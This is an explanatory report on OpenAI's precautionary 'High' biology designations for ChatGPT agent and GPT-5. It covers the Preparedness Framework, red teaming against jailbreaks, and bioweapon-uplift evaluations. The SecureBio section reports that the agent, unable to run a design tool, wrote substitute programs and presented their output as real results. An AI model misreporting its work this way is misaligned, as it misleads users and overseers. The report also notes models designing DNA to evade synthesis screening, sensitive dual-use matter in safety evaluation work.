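# OpenAI's first High biological capability designations: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

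## What did OpenAI decide in July and August 2025?

In July and August 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent and the slower reasoning model inside GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards they require. In biology, it means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own computer, came out on July 17, and GPT-5, the company's new flagship, followed on August 7. OpenAI released both systems under safeguards that it had never before treated as a condition of release.

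OpenAI did not conclude that either system could do this. A system card is the report OpenAI publishes with a model, describing its test results and safeguards. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of such a capability but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach." It repeated nearly the same sentence three weeks later in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Both decisions were therefore precautionary designations, meaning that OpenAI applied the rules for a High model without having confirmed that the model was one.

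### A different argument for release

OpenAI's earlier models had safeguards too, but more depended on them in July 2025. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology. So even if every safeguard failed, a user would get answers that broke OpenAI's rules but not, by the company's own estimate, enough help to cause a catastrophe.

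Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it can no longer rely on that argument. If the model might be able to help a novice build a weapon, OpenAI has to argue that refusals, monitoring and account bans will stop the novice from getting the help. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the release by AI Lab Watch, said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive mitigations.

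OpenAI had already put early versions of the same protections on o3, its leading reasoning model in the spring of 2025, but it had judged o3 to be below High and did not need the protections to justify the release. Although OpenAI no longer relied on the models' own limits for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, those limits may still have reduced the risk, since the company never confirmed that either model crossed the threshold.

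### From the new framework to GPT-5

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on April 15, 2025. It dropped the first version's "low" and "medium" levels and kept High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented ones. The company tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). OpenAI also wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and would soon need reliable safeguards.

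In May, Anthropic activated comparable precautions for its model Claude Opus 4, also without having determined that the model required them (*Activating ASL3 protections*).

On June 18, OpenAI publicly warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and described the defenses it was building. It gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was a little more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, saying that OpenAI expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. He also said that catching 99% of misuse would not be enough and that detection systems needed to be close to perfect.

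ChatGPT agent arrived four weeks later. It belongs to the same family of models as o3 and merges two earlier products, deep research and Operator. Deep research could search the web in many steps and write long reports, but could not operate websites. Operator could click, scroll and type in a browser, but was poor at extended analysis. The combined system also has a terminal (a text window for running code) and can connect to a user's email and files. It works on a virtual computer, so it can find a document online, download it, run a program on it and inspect the result without the user's help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives everyday examples, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, or comparing three competitors and making a slide deck. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before buying anything or sending an email.

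At launch, only paying subscribers could use the agent. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and most others got 40. OpenAI had not yet opened it to users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The High designation covered only biology and chemistry. OpenAI found the agent comparable to o3 in cybersecurity and below the High threshold, and saw no improvement on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement.

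GPT-5 reached far more people, because OpenAI made it available to every ChatGPT user (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). It is a system of several models. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, while gpt-5-thinking, the slower successor to o3, works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. A router quickly sends each request to one of them, and OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use the system. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The August designation centered on gpt-5-thinking.

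GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its API, which lets outside developers build the company's models into their own software. This made the safeguards harder to operate because API requests come through a developer, who may have thousands of customers, rather than directly from the person typing, as in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a suspicious request comes from the developer or from a customer acting without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI has since applied the designation well beyond its reasoning models, extending it to its quick-response line in the *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card.

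### How OpenAI tests a model before release

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes their capabilities harder to measure. A model that gives no useful answer to a question about a pathogen may be unable to answer, or it may be refusing. OpenAI therefore also trains a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, and uses it to measure what the system could do without its safeguards. Under the framework, the tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, so testers also use the most capable settings and the best supporting software they have.

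Even then, OpenAI regards the results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might draw out more capability. A helpful-only model is also a hazard, and OpenAI lists theft of the model among the risks its security controls have to cover.

The released model refuses prohibited questions, and people try to get around that with jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts designed to make a model produce what its developer trained it to withhold. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, single reusable methods that work on many prohibited questions. It expects anyone trying to cause severe harm would have to question a model persistently over weeks or months, so getting one prohibited answer matters much less than having a method that keeps working.

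Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Some of OpenAI's red teamers probe a helpful-only model to find out what it can do, and others attack the finished product to find out whether its safeguards hold. In its June warning, OpenAI noted that most people who are good at breaking AI models cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little practice at breaking models. It recruited both kinds of tester and paired them for the most sophisticated attacks. For gpt-5-thinking, over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours on red teaming of all kinds, including campaigns on violent attacks and on hijacking the model through malicious web pages.

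Outsiders learn the results from the system card. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its findings in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying a major model, along with a description of the safeguards if the model is above the High threshold. It may summarize or redact this information. The safeguards chapters of both 2025 cards are public summaries of an internal report and omit details that might help an attacker. Withholding those details is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check all of the evidence OpenAI relied on.

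### What High requires, and who decides

OpenAI cannot release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also have security controls while it develops the model, mainly to prevent theft. A Critical model would also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has worked out what those should be.

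The framework contains no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. Instead OpenAI has to argue that each plausible route to harm is closed off in at least one of three ways:

- Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitors catch those users before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm.
- Only people whom the company has reason to trust can use the model.

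The decision starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. It is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are, so scores alone do not settle the finding. The framework gives these options as examples, and they do not include treating a model as High without a finding either way. However, OpenAI had committed to start work on safeguards for any model that seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination.

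For a High model, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. When deciding, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

Its conclusions are only advice. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

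For both ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, the advisory group recommended treating the release as High and then found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The weight those findings deserve depends partly on the group's independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and can make a decision without the group's participation. Outside experts may test the models and share their opinions with the group, but the framework gives them no power to stop a release.

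## What does High capability in biology mean?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background."

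The threshold concerns the risk that terrorists and other non-state actors would carry out biological or chemical attacks more often. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Using ChatGPT to poison one person would break OpenAI's rules, but other safeguards are meant to deal with harm on that scale. The category includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI considers biological ones potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both.

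### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Counterfactual" means that the model's help counts only if it changes what a novice can do. Instructions that the novice could have found in a library don't count, however alarming they look. OpenAI therefore has to compare novices who have the model with similar novices who don't.

The 2021 baseline means the second novice can use search engines, textbooks and scientific papers, but not ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. OpenAI doesn't explain the choice of 2021 in the definition, but the year also appears in its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost using existing tools, such as those available as of 2021, without frontier AI.

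Other companies' thresholds are usually less specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that they typically compare a model with "other available resources." If those resources include last year's chatbots, each new model might add only a little to the previous one, and so none would ever reach the threshold. A fixed baseline measures the total of those small additions. However, researchers can only approximate a 2021 baseline, by giving their comparison group today's internet without AI tools.

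The choice of baseline year can determine whether a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement uses a 2024 baseline. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models in April 2025 would already have been very close to the threshold if the baseline were 2021.

The framework's second version gives no example of a "novice," but the first, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave the example of someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. That person has far less training than a virologist but more background in biology than most of the public.

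"Known" limits the threshold to weapons that experts already understand. Heidecke, OpenAI's safety head, said the company did not think AI was yet creating completely new biological threats and was more worried about people replicating existing ones (Fortune, 2025).

### Uplift as a difference in probabilities

The framework contains no formula, but "counterfactual assistance" can be written as a difference between two probabilities, usually called uplift:

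uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with 2021 tools)

Success here means that a novice who tries to make a known threat manages to do so. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| What the novice uses | Successes per 1,000 novices | Uplift over 2021 tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 tools | 1 | none |
| Previous model | 4 | 3 in 1,000 |
| New model | 5 | 4 in 1,000 |

The definition uses 2021 as its baseline, which gives the new model an uplift of 4 in 1,000. Comparing it only with the previous model gives a step of 1 in 1,000, which may look like little change. If "meaningful" began at 4 in 1,000, the new model would be High and the previous one would not, even though they are nearly the same. OpenAI similarly described ChatGPT agent as one of several small steps that together could carry a model across the threshold.

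The new model makes success five times as likely but raises the chance by only 0.4 percentage points, and OpenAI does not specify which measure matters. The real-world effect also depends on how many people try. A 0.4-point increase would lead to one extra success about every 25 years if there were 10 attempts a year, and four extra successes a year if there were 1,000.

### How Critical differs

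A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new "Class A" agent (a US government label for agents that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect). OpenAI estimates that such a threat could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few defenses against it. A model also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

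High is therefore mainly about how many people can make existing weapons, while Critical is about worse weapons or about removing people from the process. Critical does not always require a new weapon, since a system that made an already regulated pathogen without human help would qualify.

Some kinds of help meet neither definition, such as making it easier for an expert to create a known threat. The 2023 framework rated this "medium," a level OpenAI has since dropped. Outside specialists raised this scenario while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT agent, and the company built safeguards against it before launch even though its threshold did not require them.

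In 2023 OpenAI also rated a model High if it could help an expert develop a new threat that was not highly dangerous, reasoning that weak new threats were an early sign of catastrophic ones. Version 2 leaves this out. Mowshowitz thought version 2 had strengthened the biology thresholds and its definitions made more sense, but in this respect the definitions cover less than before.

### Where OpenAI's wordings differ

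OpenAI has described the High threshold in several ways, and the shorter versions omit parts of the definition.

| Source | Who gets help | Compared with | What the help leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI's warning, June 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | Not stated | Creating biological or chemical threats |
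| OpenAI's agent system card, summary of the threshold | A novice | Not stated | Creating severe biological harm |
| OpenAI's agent system card, threat model | Novices | Not stated | Acquiring or creating known biological threats, and deploying them |

The most important difference is between creating a threat and creating harm. Someone who grows a dangerous pathogen but has no way to spread it has created a threat without yet harming anyone. A model that made this possible would meet the framework's definition, but might not meet the one in the system card's summary. The threat model in the same card is stricter than the framework in that the novice must also deploy the weapon, but looser in that the novice can acquire the weapon instead of creating it.

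Without the 2021 baseline, a reader might compare a new model with the chatbots already on the market and conclude that it adds very little. Leaving out "known" would instead broaden the definition to include novices who make entirely new threats.

These differences probably come from summarizing rather than from changes of policy. The system card calls its version "our defined threshold," which refers to the framework. OpenAI used the full wording again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. Still, someone who read only the system cards could think the threshold was higher than it is.

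### What the definition leaves open

The biggest gap in the definition is that OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful." Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, objected that the definition could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or to one that enables all of them. The latter would make weapons available to anyone with a little training.

The framework addresses this objection only indirectly. The risk it associates with High capability is a significant increase in attacks, so a model could qualify by helping a small share of novices if enough of them tried. But OpenAI does not put a number on "significant" either, or estimate how many people would try.

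The 2026 governance document is more specific about what OpenAI means. Its examples for this level include information that is comparable to talking directly with an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals, and that allows successful troubleshooting. Step-by-step guidance with specific parameters appears one level lower, which suggests that a High model must also be able to help when something goes wrong. The examples describe the quality of the answers but don't give a success rate. The document also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

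The definition alone also leaves unclear whether a model "can provide" help that its safeguards would block. In 2023 OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding protections. In version 2 it called rerunning capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach." It now tests the helpful-only version and assesses the safeguards separately, so High describes what the model could do if it did not refuse.

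One possible safeguard OpenAI lists is removing dangerous knowledge from a model, for instance by filtering its training data. A model that never learned the material could not supply it even if it stopped refusing requests. OpenAI does not explain whether it would classify such a model as High with a good safeguard or as below High.

No single test can show that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI cannot ask novices to build a biological weapon, so it relies on written questions, expert judgment and harmless laboratory tasks. It is hard to estimate uplift from these results, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice has to complete all of them. Suppose there are five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, a test of that step will show a large improvement,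 but the overall chance will rise only to about 6%.

In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because a model can do well on the questions without being much help to an amateur in practice.

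### What happens when the evidence is inconclusive

The framework's rules reflect some of this uncertainty, since scores alone do not decide whether a model is High. If a model's scores stay below the preset level, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High, but it does not have to.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the framework lists only further research as a response. It does not specify what happens if that research is also inconclusive, or whether the burden of proof is on those who think the model is dangerous or those who think it is safe. Because the list of responses is open-ended, the group was free to recommend a precautionary designation for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, though nothing in the rules clearly required it to.

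Stein-Perlman made a related criticism, that OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do when a safety decision needs an upper bound. He suggested adding a safety buffer to allow for what better testing might reveal. In version 2, OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't describe how. It is more specific about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One option in that case is to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability.

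OpenAI described its precautionary practice more explicitly in the 2026 governance document. It wrote that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. It also wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence, and that its decisions include "appropriate safety margins." This partly answers Stein-Perlman, although OpenAI does not say how large the margins are.

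OpenAI applied the same precautionary reasoning to cybersecurity in 2026. It first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

The May 2026 document did not change the biology threshold. It repeats the High and Critical definitions almost word for word but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI announced its finding on Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

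## What did the capability tests show?

Neither ChatGPT agent nor gpt-5-thinking did clearly better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April 2025. The main exception was that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 when an answer depended on searching the scientific literature. All three models outscored most of the specialists OpenAI compared them with on some written tests, but scored below a typical specialist on another.

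OpenAI already thought o3 was close to the High threshold. It wrote in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered that risk limited because such experts already know so much. So a model that only matched o3 could be very close to High.

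### OpenAI's written tests

Both system cards include the same four written tests, and OpenAI added a fifth for GPT-5. Most of the tests are about troubleshooting, where the model has to work out why an experiment failed after a scientist followed the protocol (the written procedure).

| Test | Who built it | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form biorisk questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | None stated | Above 20% at each of five stages | Could assemble relevant information at all five stages |
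| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 40% or 22.1%, depending on the format | Above the human score | Above the human score |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% | Below both, but the best model tested | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |
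| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on 52 protocols | OpenAI, with PhD scientists | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Not yet in use | Best model tested, one point above o3 |

The long-form questions test the threat most directly, covering five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's.

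The 20% figure is only a lower bound on the scores, so it is weak evidence of how good the answers were. In April, OpenAI had already described this test as reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy for its scores to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Automated grading also adds some uncertainty. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a 2025 study from the research institute RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues used an AI grader on laboratory instructions and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

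ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI for science. Each question presents a published protocol with a serious error added, describes the result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options and had models write short answers, which is harder and closer to real work. For comparison, it also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%, the latter presumably based on the answers they agreed on as a group.

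No model reached either score on either card. ChatGPT agent still scored highest in August, ahead of gpt-5-thinking. However, Epoch AI questions what ProtocolQA measures, because the errors in its protocols are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

The fourth test targets tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up from experience or from colleagues and rarely write down. Some questions require knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Others are meant to be answerable only by someone who has tried the procedure. OpenAI never published the questions, so models could not have found the answers online. All the models it tested for the two 2025 releases scored above 63%, higher than roughly four in five of the PhD experts, but none beat the consensus score of 80%. In August, o3 still had the highest score.

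For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions about each protocol, based on realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% as an "indicative threshold" for models. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3, a difference of one or two questions out of 156.

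The models did better against experts on tacit knowledge than on published protocols, which is surprising because published material should be easier for them. The format may explain part of this, since the tacit knowledge test is multiple choice and ProtocolQA requires the model to write its own answers. But format can't be a general explanation, because Epoch AI reports that models do better on written answers than on one kind of multiple-choice question in SecureBio's virology test. The experts and the scoring also differed between tests, so "better than most experts" on one and "worse than the median expert" on another can't be compared directly.

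### Why the virologists' score fell from 40% to 22.1%

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied the virology questions. Many of them include images, such as a photograph of a failed experiment. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with an average human score of 40%. Three weeks later, after the format of the test had changed, it compared GPT-5 with a median expert score of 22.1%.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with questions that each had one correct option. SecureBio then recommended a harder version in which several statements may be correct. A test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct statements and none of the incorrect ones. Epoch AI notes that SecureBio also used this format to test its human experts, virologists who answered questions in their own subfields with internet access.

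If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert has about a 22% chance (0.74⁵) of getting all five right. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a question with four answer choices. With this format, a score of 22.1% can therefore reflect fairly good knowledge of virology.

The models beat the human score in both formats. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI did not treat as High, also beat it in the easier format. By OpenAI's own judgment, then, beating the virologists could not establish High capability. The helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, even when it could browse the web.

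### SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also gave SecureBio access to both systems before release. Eight members of its AI team tested the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent by typing questions into ChatGPT. This took time, so they used small sets of questions, some that o3 usually got wrong and some that it always got right. They found the agent roughly level with o3, except on tasks that benefited from finding and analyzing several sources.

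The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually missed. Some answers appeared in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four questions correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

With only ten questions, an agent that had o3's 15% chance on each one would still get four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 usually missed, which favors any model whose weaknesses differ from o3's. But the agent failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had chosen in a similar way, so the selection alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Better searching is a plausible explanation.

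The agent seemed to change while SecureBio was running two other tests, which cover practical work with dangerous human pathogens and general molecular biology. It stopped searching and reasoning at length and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Those results are weak evidence of what the system could do when it was working normally.

SecureBio also gave the agent some longer tasks, with mixed results:

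- The agent had a perfect score in nearly every run when it had to write code to design DNA fragments that fit together.
- It partly succeeded at a simulated task of obtaining a pathogen by getting around an established control, and it avoided an error that had stopped most earlier models.
- It could not install or run a biological design tool. It wrote substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real tool, which o3 had also done after similar failures.

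Agents have since become better at handling such tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that the seven agents they tested could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The researchers recommended testing the agents' design abilities next.

Two virologists from SecureBio then spent about ten hours questioning ChatGPT agent freely. They found it better than earlier models at giving accurate citations and links, including to obscure publications. It could also handle several related requests at once, combining background, experimental design and practical help. SecureBio judged that the agent could make some operational tasks easier for a malicious user, and that it was more accurate than o3 at identifying the actions that would cause the most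 harm for the least effort. These findings are expert impressions rather than scores, but they cover searching for and combining information, which short written questions mostly don't test.

OpenAI separately hired experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, to test whether a version of the agent without safeguards could help design a new biological weapon. The model was good at bringing together published research on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing a threat that would be new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the conversations as Critical. This is some evidence that ChatGPT agent was below the Critical threshold, but much weaker evidence about whether it reached High, which concerns known threats.

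### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5

SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking through the API, so it could run whole tests ten times each. The table gives the average scores that OpenAI published. The standard deviations between runs were 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Grok 4 is a model from xAI.

| Model | Virology | Virology, text only | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
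| gpt-5-thinking | 41.4% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | 37.7% | 40.6% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| o3 | 42.0% | 44.8% | 58.3% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| o3, helpful-only | – | 40.4% | 46.0% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | 45.8% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 37.4% |
| Human experts | 22.6% | – | 30.8% | 32.4% | – |

The scores of gpt-5-thinking and o3 differed by more than two points on only two tests. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking scored 4.6 points lower on human pathogens and 3.5 points higher on World-Class Biology. Grok 4 scored close to both on most tests, so OpenAI was not the only company with models at this level.

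All the models beat the average human scores by a wide margin. If anything, the comparison favors the humans, because each expert answered only selected questions suited to their expertise, while the models answered every question.

The helpful-only versions often scored lower than the ordinary ones. On the human pathogen test, the gap was about 11 points for gpt-5-thinking and 12 for o3. Removing the refusals may have made these models somewhat less capable. The comparison isn't exact, since SecureBio tested versions of gpt-5-thinking from different dates. Still, the ordinary models rarely refused these questions, so their scores on the human pathogen test are probably a better measure of what GPT-5 and o3 could do.

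On longer tasks, the ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt, so SecureBio compared the helpful-only versions. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing DNA fragments that fit together | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Designing them to get past safety screening | 0.579 | 0.493 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Planning a virology design in detail | 0.825 | 0.830 |

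The screening in the second task is the check that synthetic DNA companies run on orders. GPT-5 did better than o3 on that task and worse or about the same on the others. On the robot task, experienced humans scored 0.22, the same as o3. Both the scores and SecureBio's own questioning of gpt-5-thinking indicated that it was broadly similar to o3 in capability.

### How accurate are the scores?

OpenAI treats these scores as a lower bound, even though it ran the GPT-5 tests with the model set to give longer answers than API customers could request.

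But web browsing can inflate scores, because a model that finds the answer to a test question online gets credit for reasoning it didn't do. AI researchers call this contamination. OpenAI blocked certain websites during ProtocolQA, used a classifier to flag cheating, and had people review every flagged case.

Contamination can change whether a model appears to outperform experts. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing had scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%, a difference of about one question on the 108-question test. In July, after more work to remove contamination, it lowered o3's score and reported that every model was below the expert median.

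Blocking too much would also be a mistake, because real users of ChatGPT agent can search the web, and the system is useful partly because it can find obscure information. The problem is answers that are online only because someone has published or discussed the test. TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test largely avoid this by using unpublished questions.

The small number of questions makes it hard to rank models with similar scores. A score of about 36% on 156 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a different set of equally hard questions could easily have given a score several points higher or lower. OpenAI's published error bars mostly leave out this uncertainty because they show how much a model's answers vary when it tries the same questions again, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can be too narrow. A difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking on any single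 test is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable, but their similar results across many tests are stronger evidence that they are close.

### Do written tests measure biological risk?

These tests measure how well the model answers on its own. They don't directly measure uplift, because no novices took part. Whether a good score means danger depends on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon is knowing what to do, and researchers disagree about that.

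In June 2025, shortly before the two releases, Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. It concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. One problem is that a multiple-choice test can't measure physical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Another is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. OpenAI's tests barely address physical skill or access to a laboratory.

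Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not said which test scores would be worrying. Two months later OpenAI gave a figure for TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile of 12 experts, but did not explain why that score should correspond to danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) had similar doubts about the wider research, which they considered early-stage and limited in its methods.

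By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing assessments give a false sense of security and that the field has exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who had no formal expertise but taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make explosives. They also point to past efforts to write down how to construct viruses, which suggest that much tacit knowledge can be put into words.

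Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024, including a version of GPT-4o, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They found the guidance accurate and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user. In the June 2025 preprint of the paper, they added that tests overlook the help models give to people who already have some skill, and that it may already be too late for better tests to make a difference.

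The accuracy of the instructions matters because it suggests that missing information was no longer the main obstacle. But Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, which doesn't show how often a beginner could follow it successfully. The explosives case is also an imperfect comparison, since chemicals don't need to be kept alive. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk from SecureBio's AI team, reported that the team had confirmed AI-written protocols in real laboratories. If a protocol works for a trained scientist, the instructions are sound, but a novice might still fail to carry them out.

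Both sides consider the tests inadequate and disagree mainly about whether they overstate or understate the danger. Epoch AI is somewhere in between. It gives much more weight to SecureBio's virology test than to ProtocolQA, because the virology questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. It also notes that not all tacit knowledge is physical, that virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. It therefore thought Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 were largely justified, even though the evidence of danger was weak.

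That seems the best reading of OpenAI's results too. High scores on unpublished troubleshooting questions make it harder to argue that a model is useless to a novice, but they can't show how many novices would succeed. Some of the evidence needed to settle the matter may never become public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the uncertainty partly to secrecy and to legal limits on testing.

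Later models have scored higher on the same kinds of tests. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on its virology test, beating gpt-5-thinking (41.4%) and every human expert who had taken the test. Two months later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, 20 points above gpt-5-thinking.

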